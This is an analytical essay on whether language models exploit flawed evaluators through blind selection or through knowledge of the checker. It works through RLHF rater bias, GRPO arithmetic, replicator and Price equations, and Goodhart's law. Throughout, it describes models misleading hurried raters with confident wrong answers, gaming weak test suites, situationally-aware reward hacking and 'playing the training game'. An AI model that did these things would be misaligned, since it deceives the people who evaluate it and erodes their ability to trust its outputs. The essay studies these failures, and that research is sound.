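# Selection without representation as an explanation of evaluator exploitation

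## What the explanation claims

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on scores. The model writes many outputs, a checker scores them, and the training procedure makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The checker can be a human rater, a second model that predicts human ratings, a suite of automatic tests, or another AI acting as a judge. Checkers make mistakes, and trained models often end up producing exploits, which are outputs that score well because of a checker's mistake and not because they did the task. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, defines as improving a measured objective through its omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome.

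Suppose a model has to choose between two answers to a question about a long story. It picks the wrong one and defends it firmly, with what reads like evidence from the text. The rater has three minutes, too little time to read the story, and approves the answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set up nearly this situation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that raters approved a model's wrong answers more often after the model was trained than before.

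The selection-only explanation is that a given exploit arose by selection, with no representation of the checker in the model. For example, raters approved confident wrong answers, training made whatever won approval more common, and after enough rounds the model gives confident wrong answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on confident error in language models, argues that models learn to produce what looks like knowledge because raters reward it. Similarly, a harmless fly can evolve to look like a wasp without any information about the birds that leave it alone. The rival explanation is that the model had information about what a person with three minutes cannot verify, and wrote its answer to fit.

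### How checkers go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train on human judgement, puts two imperfect stand-ins between the model and the quality that people actually want. Wen and colleagues describe both as substitutes for true correctness, which takes experts with unlimited time to establish. The first is the rating of an ordinary person in a hurry. The second is the output of a reward model, a network trained to predict such ratings, which is used because having a person rate every output in a training run would be too expensive. This output is called the proxy reward, and training uses it in place of real quality. Human ratings can be wrong, and the reward model inherits their errors and can add its own.

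The faults of human raters are fairly well known. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in model outputs and another group to rate the overall quality of the same outputs. Refusals lowered the overall rating most and factual errors much less, plausibly because a refusal is obvious and a false statement takes work to find. They then instructed models to write either assertively or hesitantly, and compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful annotation. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers.

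Reward models have a related bias against expressions of doubt. In a test that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Training against such scores tends to remove hedges, including warranted ones. The human preference data that the same study examined shows no sign that people like emphasis, since expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the texts that raters had rejected.

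Automatic tests avoid these biases but have a coverage problem. A test suite checks a program only on chosen inputs, so a program can pass and still fail on every other input. Wen and colleagues deliberately based their training score for programs on only the two easiest of an average of 34 available tests, because their human raters also relied on a few simple tests. When a model works as an agent, with a command line and a file system, it may also have access to the files and programs used to check its work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that come across a parser, a metadata file or a scoring script during ordinary work and find a weakness in it.

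An AI judge's verdict depends on how it applies its rubric. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a change to a production system's instructions raised a judge's pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used vocabulary that the judge tended to favour, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### What counts as representing the checker

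A representation of the checker is an internal state that carries information about the checker and that the model's behaviour depends on. Both conditions are necessary, and a model that produces exploits can relate to this definition in four ways.

A model that exploits its evaluator may hold no information about evaluators at all. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which people rewarded a policy (the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability) for grabbing a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. It is hard to see how this policy would have learned facts about human viewers.

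Or the model may respond to features that merely correlate with the checker's errors. Perhaps it writes more firmly when the passage is long, and long passages happen to be the ones raters can't verify in time. An internal state that tracks passage length then carries some statistical information about when raters err, but it is still a state about the passage. If the rater gets an hour and a searchable text for the same passage, and the model is told so, a model that tracks only length will write exactly as before.

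Selection without representation can produce behaviour that looks like knowledge of the test. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms, simple self-copying programs, that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. A fixed response to some input that occurred only during testing would produce the same behaviour.

A language model that has read about crowdworkers, annotation guidelines and unit tests, and can answer questions about them, can also give a confident wrong answer without using any of that knowledge. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) provides some evidence that models can know about a checker without acting on it. Models could tell what flawed coding tests would accept before they began exploiting the tests often, and they still could after a better reward had suppressed the exploits.

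In the remaining case, knowledge of the checker drives the output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model given the belief that the checkers in its training prefer double quotation marks in code. In one rollout (a single sampled attempt at a task), the prompt contained nothing about the checker, but the model brought up the preference in its written reasoning, confirmed that every string used double quotes, and concluded that the checker should reward this. The rollout shows a model citing its knowledge of a checker as a reason, but it does not prove that the belief was the cause, because written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what caused an output.

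The selection-only explanation is compatible with a model that knows about raters and tests, as all large language models do. It requires that the exploit not depend on that knowledge.

An agent can represent the checker without knowing that it is being evaluated and without aiming at a high score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* distinguishes representing the checker from knowing about the evaluation. Its instructions to the agents never mention evaluation, but the agents still find flaws in the mechanics. An agent that learns how a parser fails and writes a file to make it fail has used information about the checker, even if it doesn't know that it is being tested. Similarly, a model might use what it knows about a test suite to finish a tedious task sooner rather than to get a high score.

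### Three strengths of claim

People who appeal to selection may be claiming that it can produce exploits, that it produced a particular observed exploit, or that it produces all exploits. These claims need very different support.

Selection alone can almost certainly favor outputs that exploit an evaluator, even if the model has no representation of that evaluator. Best-of-n sampling, for example, draws n outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the checker overrates confident errors, more of them will get through, even though the model has not changed and so cannot have learned anything about the checker. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise points to accounts in which qualities that an evaluation leaves out stay neglected without any malicious agent.

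Saying that selection alone produced a particular exploit is a claim about the exploit's history. To test it, one would want to know how often the model produced such outputs before training, whether the checker scored them highly, and whether the behaviour changes when the model learns that the checker is different. A plausible selection story does not establish the claim, because a model that did use knowledge of its checker would produce much of the same evidence.

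A single exploit that depended on a representation of the checker would refute the universal claim. The claim is hard to defend because models have read about their own kind of training and sometimes reason about it in writing. The case for selection does not require it.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument took its present form in two essays from 2022. Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" objected to describing trained models as if they sought reward. On Turner's account, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, training strengthens the computations the robot used to spot and grab the trash. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part in the act. Turner also rejected the inference from "training selects for reward" to "the trained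 model aims at reward". Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that mostly aim at other things. Selection for reward is also equally selection for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restated part of this with dogs. Someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest, until eventually there is a dog that sits on command. No dog ever got a biscuit, whereas in the usual picture a trainer gives a dog a biscuit for sitting and the dog learns to sit for biscuits. The analogy exaggerates, since training adjusts one network and does not cull a population. The post also uses CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved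 the coin, the trained agent still ran right. Going to the coin and going right had led to the same reward during training, and the agent had learned to go right.

Ringer then divided the standard worry about RLHF, that models will deceive people to get more reward, into two. The first, which is the selection-only explanation in outline, is that raters may approve things they would reject if they knew more, and training will then make those things more common. The second is that training might produce a model with a goal that correlates with approval, and the model might deceive people to reach that goal.

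Both essays are about what models want, while the selection-only explanation is about what they know and use, and neither automatically implies the other. A model could know a great deal about raters and be indifferent to ratings. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer also covers an agent that reliably chooses reward over the task but has no explicit representation of reward. Ringer's observation that the model never "sees" the reward does not show that it lacks knowledge of raters, because it can learn how they judge from the text it reads. Turner partly conceded this in 2025, adding that he had not understood, when writing, that pretraining on text would let a language model have thoughts about reward early on, and that RLHF may well reinforce them.

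The version closest to the present question comes from Wahi, who wrote in September 2026 that there is "no requirement that the optimizer explicitly understand the evaluator's defect", because keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on those that exploit it. The optimizer here is the training or selection process, not the model. This distinction hardly matters for best-of-n, but it matters for a model whose weights have changed over thousands of updates, because a training process that does not represent the defect can still produce a model that does.

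### The opposing picture

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, describes such a model. The essay imagines a company that trains a system named Alex on human feedback across a wide range of difficult tasks until it can do scientific research. Cotra argues that a system that capable would understand its own training very well, including the psychology of its raters, much as an English major might know how a professor's political biases affect essay grades. Because raters make systematic errors, a deceptive answer will sometimes score higher than an honest one. A model that tries to look as good as possible, and knowingly ignores what the raters intended whenever that raises its score, will therefore score higher overall than an honest one. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". Better raters don't remove its advantage unless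 they eliminate every case in which the model could tell that dishonesty would score higher.

Ngo and colleagues make a similar case in terms of situational awareness, the ability to apply knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions, including knowledge of how people will respond and which behaviour supervisors are looking for. They expect it to lead to "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a policy behaves as intended most of the time and exploits a flaw only where it predicts that nobody will notice. They accept that exploits can arise without such awareness, since they treat the claw as ordinary reward hacking, but their concern is with the situationally-aware kind they expect later.

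Ringer replied that the training game could happen, but only after training had somehow made the model goal-directed. Cotra's scenario more or less meets this condition by assuming that Alex is a skilled planner. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, takes a position between them. Citing both Turner and Ringer, he treats the claim that a given kind of training will produce a reward-seeking model as a substantive hypothesis that the structure of training does not settle. But he also thinks the hypothesis deserves extra weight from the start, because aiming at something near reward leads to highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a model that understands its situation. This seems right, but it only concerns which models would score well and leaves open which of them training actually finds.

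### What turns on the answer

If exploits can spread with no representation of the checker, then failing to find one is only weak evidence that a model's answers are sound. A developer who finds no mention of raters in a model's reasoning and concludes that its answers are sound will miss the confident wrong ones. Wen and colleagues found something similar with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs on cue, the probing method scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On a model that had come to mislead raters through ordinary RLHF, it did no better than chance. The second model may have had no deliberate deception to detect, or its deception may have had a different signature.

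A model without a representation of its evaluator would still be safer in some ways. It cannot save its exploits for the raters who are least likely to catch them, because it has no information about who is checking. Its exploits should also generalize differently. A model with a habit of confident assertion will bluff whenever the questions look familiar, even to an expert who knows the answer, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right after the coin had moved. A model that uses what it knows about its audience would hedge for the expert and bluff for the novice. If it is told that the developers have repaired a test suite, it may stop at once or turn to a gap that they left, whereas a habit persists until further training weakens it. Cotra's fears about deployment depend on this flexibility. A strategy of doing whatever the overseers will reward can take new and much more dangerous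 forms once the overseers lose track of what the model is doing, and it is difficult to see how a confident tone could do the same.

When developers penalise the exploits they catch, the exploits that remain are subtler. Ngo and colleagues warn that a policy may be learning which unwanted behaviours go unnoticed. Selection alone would leave the same exploits, because a penalty can only remove what somebody noticed. This common observation therefore does not help to decide between the two explanations.

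## How training reinforces whatever passes the check

Penalties and rewards both reach a model as numbers that the training program attaches to finished outputs. These numbers don't record why the checker assigned them. Exploits can become more common through this process even if the model has no representation of the checker. If the model does have one and uses it, the same process can strengthen it.

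### One training step

The current model writes several answers to a prompt. The answers differ because the model picks each word at random according to its own probabilities. The checker scores the answers, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network. This makes answers with above-average scores slightly more probable and answers with below-average scores slightly less probable.

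Methods that work this way are policy-gradient methods. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to output y on prompt x, r for the score, and b for a baseline, usually the average score on that prompt. The program moves the parameters in this direction:

> average over sampled outputs of (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is a list with one entry per parameter that shows how much a small increase in that parameter would change the log probability of the output. The program can compute this list from the model, the prompt and the output, without the checker. The checker contributes only r. The difference r − b, which researchers call the advantage, scales the update and determines whether it makes the output more or less likely. A rater who spent an hour with the story and a rater who just liked the opening sentence can both send a 1, and training will reinforce the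 story equally in either case.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used version of this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces it to the DeepSeekMath project. For each group of rollouts on the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

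Suppose that eight rollouts attempt a programming problem. Seven fail and score 0, and one scores 1 because it exploits a gap in the tests. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the exploit's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure's is about −0.38. If the passing rollout had solved the problem properly, the numbers would have been the same. They depend slightly on how the group's standard deviation is computed, and *OR Else* (2026) points out that there is more than one convention. The other common convention gives about +2.47 and −0.35.

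Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare passes a stronger push. When four of eight rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of +1. A lone pass has over two and a half times that advantage, but without the division the ratio would be only 1.75. The textbook describes this as a bias in the method: when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow. A lone pass is more likely to be an exploit on problems that the model can rarely solve than on easy ones, and GRPO amplifies it. If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so on an impossible problem it has nothing to learn from until an exploit passes.

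GRPO also gives every word in a rollout the same advantage. When a bluff about a story passes, training raises the probability of the confident opening, the invented quotation and even a stray comma. Commas are just as common in answers that fail, so over many rollouts the increases and decreases roughly cancel. The invented quotation appears mostly in answers that pass, so its increases accumulate without anything in the process having to identify it as the part that fooled the rater.

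### The link to natural selection

The resemblance to evolution becomes exact in a simplified case. Suppose the model can give only a fixed list of outputs, each with its own adjustable number. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The research group Geodesic uses this set-up as a toy model of reinforcement learning and shows that the policy gradient changes each output's number by p(r − r̄), where p is the output's current probability, r its score and r̄ the average score. An output gains quickly if it scores well and the model already produces it often.

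The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move. A variant, the natural gradient, measures it by how far the probabilities move, and this removes one factor of p from the change in the numbers. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the result for the probabilities themselves:

> dp/dt = p(r − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to model the shares of competing types in a population. In their use, r is a type's reproductive success. Types that reproduce more than average become more common and the others become rarer, even though no organism in the equation has information about its environment.

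Training matches the replicator equation exactly only for a softmax policy over a fixed list of outputs, trained with the natural gradient on the true average scores. Ordinary gradient training follows what *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* calls a "warped" version. Both versions concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs, but they treat ties differently. Under the replicator equation, two outputs with equal scores keep the same ratio. Under the ordinary gradient, if two outputs tie for the highest score and something else scores lower, the one that started out more common increases its lead, which Geodesic calls a rich-get-richer effect. Real training also estimates the averages from a handful of rollouts, so chance in the first few steps can decide which of two equal-scoring outputs becomes dominant.

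*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows another limit of the replicator equation. The paper's update rule for neural networks matches a step-by-step version of the equation, in which each output's share is multiplied by the exponential of its score and then rescaled. But they match only in the tabular case, where every output has its own entry in a table. A language model's outputs all depend on the same parameters, so the replicator equation is only a rough guide to how it learns.

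### An example with bluffing

In the earlier example, a model answers questions about a long story for a rater with three minutes. Suppose its answers to one question fall into three groups. 30% are correct, and the rater approves 90% of these. Another 60% are honest failures, such as admitting that it could not find the passage, and the rater never approves them. The remaining 10% are bluffs, which are wrong but confident, and the rater approves half of them.

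The average pass rate is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.32. The replicator equation then gives the rate at which each share changes:

- correct answers: 0.30 × (0.9 − 0.32) = +0.174
- honest failures: 0.60 × (0 − 0.32) = −0.192
- bluffs: 0.10 × (0.5 − 0.32) = +0.018

Bluffs become more common because they score above average, and the average is low because most answers are honest failures. The ordinary gradient gives smaller changes in the same directions (+0.071, −0.078 and +0.008).

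As correct answers become more common, they raise the average pass rate. Once it exceeds 0.5, bluffs pass less often than average and start to decline. In this example, that happens early, when bluffs have reached only about 11% of answers, and they have nearly disappeared by the end of training. If the model instead cannot solve the problem and starts with 90% honest failures and 10% bluffs, bluffs still pass half the time and nothing passes more often. So the average can never exceed 0.5, and bluffs increase until they are almost all the model produces.

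The solutions of the replicator equation for the two cases are given below. Each unit of time represents a fixed but arbitrary amount of training.

| Training time | Solvable: correct | Solvable: honest failure | Solvable: bluff | Unsolvable: bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 15% |
| 5 | 94% | 2% | 4% | 58% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 94% |

Even on the solvable problem, the share of remaining wrong answers that are bluffs rises from one in seven at the start to two in three at time 5 and nearly all at time 10. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a great success and miss that the remaining errors had become much harder for users to spot.

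Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how far the process goes. For plain scores without GRPO's rescaling, the best policy under a standard penalty of strength β has exactly the shares that the replicator equation reaches at time 1/β. A strong penalty therefore stops the growth of bluffing on unsolvable problems early, but it also stops honest learning at the same point.

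Improving a model's skill does not drive out an exploit that passes more often than honest work. In one case in Geodesic's toy model, a faithful attempt succeeds on 80% of tasks and an exploit always passes. Because the exploit passes more often, it eventually takes over if training goes on long enough, and the starting shares determine how long that takes. If the two start out equally common, the exploit wins. If the exploit starts out rare enough, the model learns the faithful solution first and the exploit replaces it later. With sampled rollouts, there is some chance that the model finds the exploit early and keeps it, even when the starting shares look safe.

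Rosu and Wang (2026) report something close to the bluffing example in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation on its own. One score measured how concerning the findings looked, and the other was a pass or fail on whether the auditor had dealt with a behaviour planted in the target. Training led the auditor to exploit both scores by manufacturing alarming findings or narrating conclusions it had not established. Training became more robust when a judge compared two investigations of the same target, though they also had to mix in targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms rare. In terms of the bluffing example, these changes made bluffs compete with an alternative and pass less often. The result fits the selection account well, but it does not rule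 out that the auditor used information about the judge.

### Price's equation

The replicator equation tracks individual outputs, but people who worry about exploits usually care about traits that many outputs share, such as a confident tone. In 1970, the evolutionary theorist George Price published an equation for the average value of a trait. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the same equation for language model training.

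For each output, take the factor by which a training step multiplied its probability. An output that became 10% more probable has a factor of 1.1. Then:

> change in a trait's average = covariance of the factor with the trait + transmission

The covariance is positive, and the trait spreads, when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain more probability. The transmission term covers any change in how much of the trait the same output has after the training step. This term is zero for traits of the text, because a sycophantic sentence is just as sycophantic whichever version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for a trait that researchers measure inside the network, because the network can change how it encodes the same idea.

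The equation gives the familiar answer for the bluffing example. Bluffs that pass make up 0.05 of all answers. If passing and bluffing were unrelated, that share would be 0.32 × 0.10 = 0.032. The difference, 0.018, is the covariance, and it equals the growth rate of bluffing.

The equation also covers traits that the checker ignores. Suppose the rater does not care about tone, but all bluffs, two thirds of correct answers and a sixth of honest failures sound confident. Then 40% of answers sound confident, and confident answers that pass make up 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.23 of the total. Subtracting 0.40 × 0.32 gives +0.102. Confidence grows more than five times as fast as bluffing, mostly because it accompanies correct answers. A developer who saw the tone change might conclude that the model had learned to match the rater's preference, but in this example the rater has no preference about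 tone.

Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and first tested it on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each. They gave each output a hidden quality, which determined its chance of reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. During training, the trait increased where the correlation was positive and decreased where it was negative.

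Their test on a real but small language model, with half a billion parameters, is closer to the exploits at issue here. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included an answer suggested by another person. Training rewarded only correct answers. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then measured whether changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. When the training suggestions were right at least half of the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong one. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect. The questions had four options, so a suggestion that was right 25% of the time was no better than a guess, and the model gained nothing by following it.

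The answer key in this experiment had no mistakes, but checking answers against it could not show whether the model had calculated an answer or copied it, and copying was often rewarded. A model can learn to copy without any information about answer keys, as long as it sometimes copies and the copied answers are right often enough.

Summed over training, the covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in this habit, averaged over runs. This match mainly shows that the researchers estimated the terms of Price's equation well, because the equation follows from the definitions of those terms. As Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, the equation accounts for changes between two existing versions of a model and does not forecast the later one.

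### From accounting to forecasts

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes an assumption from population genetics about how a behaviour's scores affect its growth. The Beam developers wanted to predict which behaviours would spread during reinforcement learning, starting from the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. A behaviour's frequency after that stage helped predict its later frequency, but reinforcement learning could change it dramatically. Their predictions were more accurate when they combined the starting frequency with the behaviour's selective advantage, which is how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, measured in the standard deviations that GRPO uses. They used a replicator-type equation with one constant for the speed of learning, fitted the constant on a single run, and compared the equation's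 predictions with what happened across 318 runs.

This is better evidence for selection than a match with Price's equation, since the predictions could have failed. It suggests that frequency and reward are much of what one needs to predict which behaviours will grow. It does not settle what happens inside the model as they grow, because a behaviour that relied on information about the checker would also have a starting frequency and a selective advantage, and the same equation would apply to it.

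*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, another attempt to explain why traits spread. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their mathematical framework breaks down the change in how often a trait occurs into the training pressures behind it and quantifies them. It is meant to let developers change the pressure that makes an unwanted trait more common. Without knowing which pressure that is, they can only suppress the trait after it appears. The researchers also hope that measurements will help people compare the verbal arguments that have so far dominated the subject. They verified the framework on a range of training pipelines and models.

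It also predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. A rough argument makes this plausible. If a developer divides a training run equally among ten kinds of task, a trick that exploits one test suite can pass in only a tenth of the run, so training reinforces it only there. A strategy that works on all ten kinds is reinforced throughout the run, provided that what the model learns on one kind of task carries over to the others. The general strategy can then overtake the trick even if it starts out much rarer.

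A habit can generalise without the model representing the checker. A confident tone may work on any hurried rater, and copying a suggested answer works wherever suggestions are usually right. Varied training should favour reward-seeking most clearly where checkers differ so much that no fixed habit satisfies them all, because a model that works out what each checker accepts can pass more often than one that treats them alike. For this effect, the variety of checkers would matter more than the variety of tasks.

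### Where the analogy with evolution breaks down

In the replicator equation, an output's share depends only on its own score and the average score. In a neural network, changing the probability of one output also changes the probabilities of many others, because they share parameters. When training reinforces a bluff about one story, it also makes bluffs about other stories more likely, including stories no rater has checked. The arithmetic models of Soubki and colleagues, for example, followed wrong suggestions on a fixed set of test questions that played no part in their rewards. By contrast, a fly that benefits from looking like a wasp passes its markings only to its offspring.

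Shared parameters can spread an exploit from problems where it wins to problems where it would otherwise have lost. In the bluffing example, correct answers eventually drive out bluffs on the solvable question. But if the same parameters also govern the model's behavior on unsolvable questions, where bluffing always wins, training on those questions reinforces bluffing and may also make it more likely on the solvable one. The size of this effect depends on how similarly the network treats the two kinds of question, and the replicator equation has no term for that similarity.

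Another difference is that the update changes parameters, and it changes them most where a small adjustment would have made the rewarded output more probable. This is roughly why, as Turner argued, reward strengthens the computations that led up to it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this idea to motivations, meaning high-level features of the network that lie between the input and the machinery that selects words. It discusses the hypothesis that training reinforces these features along with the outputs. If a model bluffed partly because an internal state indicated that the rater had little time, a passing score would then also strengthen the use of that state.

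A bluff gets the same score whether it comes from a habit or from information about the rater. In another version of Geodesic's toy model, the competing items are patterns of internal processing instead of outputs. A well-motivated pattern and a badly motivated one do equally well on the training task but behave differently elsewhere. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two look identical throughout training, then diverge in new situations according to which pattern was more common at the start. Likewise, if four in five bluffs come from a habit and the rest from information about the rater, and both kinds pass equally often, the replicator equation keeps the ratio at four to one. Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as proof about language models. It also cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who built models from deliberate mixtures of behaviours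 and found similar learning, though in an artificial setting.

Soubki and colleagues come closest to observing selection act on internal states. They followed 15 features inside a two-billion-parameter model while it trained on school-level mathematics problems. In general, features that correlated positively with reward at the start became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. But the researchers had frozen the part of the network that computed the features, to keep the measurements comparable. The features changed because the model was writing different text, so the experiment does not show that training strengthened the computations behind them.

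Gradient training can also bring into use a representation that the model had but did not act on. Evolution has to wait for a mutation that connects a sense organ to a behaviour, whereas the gradient has an entry for every parameter, including connections whose strength is currently zero. Suppose a model that cannot solve a problem bluffs 10% of the time, and an internal state registers whether the rater is rushed, perhaps because the prompt mentions a time limit. At first the state has no influence on bluffing. Half of the raters are rushed and approve 90% of bluffs, and the other half approve 10%. One parameter controls the overall tendency to bluff, and another controls how much that tendency rises for rushed raters and falls for the rest. For a two-way softmax choice between bluffing and honest failure, the ordinary gradient raises the first parameter at a rate of 0.045 and the second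 at 0.036.

The model thus learns to bluff and learns which raters to bluff, both at almost the same speed. By the definition used here, it now has a representation of the checker, because its state carries information about the rater and its behaviour depends on that information. Scores alone produced this representation, and the training program never had any information about time limits. The second parameter grows only because the raters differ in a way that the model can detect. If every rater approved half of the bluffs, that parameter would not grow, and the model would learn to bluff all of them equally.

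Some training methods supply information about the checker more directly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a second predictor, the critic, to estimate the score that an output will get. In some implementations the critic shares most of its parameters with the policy, so the network that writes the answers also develops features that predict the checker's scores. The policy may or may not use those features. GRPO has no critic, so a model trained with it must get information about the checker from earlier training text, its prompts, or the pattern of which outputs pass.

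## Goodhart's law and which errors grow

The replicator equation describes how high-scoring outputs spread, whatever the scores measure. Goodhart's law describes what then happens to the link between score and quality. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually state the law as a warning that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

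### Four ways a score can fail

Regressional Goodhart needs only a noisy score. When a reward model scores a hundred summaries, the winner is probably better than average, but it is probably also lucky, so its score overstates its quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which quality and noise are independent and normally distributed:

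> expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real and half is luck, but quality never falls as the score rises.

Quality can fall as scores rise if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are rare but not vanishingly rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

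In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes outputs out of the range where the score tracked quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone optimizes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Careful answers often cite sources, so an AI judge may reward citations, but training a model to add citations does not make it careful.

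In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals causes the failure. For example, a model that knows its rater opens only the first link could put its one real source first and invent the others.

### Which variants need a model of the checker

The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law clearly don't require a representation of the evaluator. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal set-up, a regulator keeps whatever scores above a threshold it sets, and that is enough to produce both. They mention evolution as another source of this selection pressure.

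The causal variant requires an intervention, but the intervention can come from ignorance. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute it to mistakes about what causes what or to a lack of foresight. A training step is an intervention of this kind when it makes citations more common because they appeared in answers that passed.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law into two groups. One follows Campbell's law, which says that people corrupt indicators that others use for decisions. In their version, the regulator's score equals quality plus some error, and the agent learns which score the regulator has chosen. The agent then favours outcomes that combine what it wants with a large error, so that it gets its way when the regulator selects high scores. To do this, the agent needs information about where the score is wrong.

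The other group takes its name from a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The breeders in the story understood the scheme. But cobra farms would also spread without anyone working out the scheme's flaw if a few farmers already kept cobras for some other reason, grew rich on the payments, and had neighbours who copied rich farmers. The policy that learned to hold its claw in front of the camera is a similar case. So the adversarial variant requires a model of the measure only when the agent chooses its behaviour based on the measure's flaws.

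*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes a related objection, that the scheme defines the adversarial variant in terms of agents and the others statistically. Its author is not very sure that this matters, but it does here because the categories overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that an agent can cause any of the other types of failure. An answer that is too long for the reward model to judge properly is an extremal failure whether the length comes from a habit or from knowledge of the reward model. Classifying an exploit as extremal therefore does not show which of these produced it.

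### Best-of-n and the winner's curse

Best-of-n is the cleanest case of selection because the model's weights never change. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item, which economists call the winner's curse. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that best-of-n has the same problem. The more candidates there are, the more likely the checker is to have badly overrated one of them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rises and then falls as the number of samples grows.

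Selection also moves the outputs away from what the base model would normally produce. Researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the new distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the divergence is at most

> log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw from the base model is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws then has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹ at rank u, and the formula is the average logarithm of this density. Its value is about 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

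Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that the same one rarely comes up twice. If a model has just two outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

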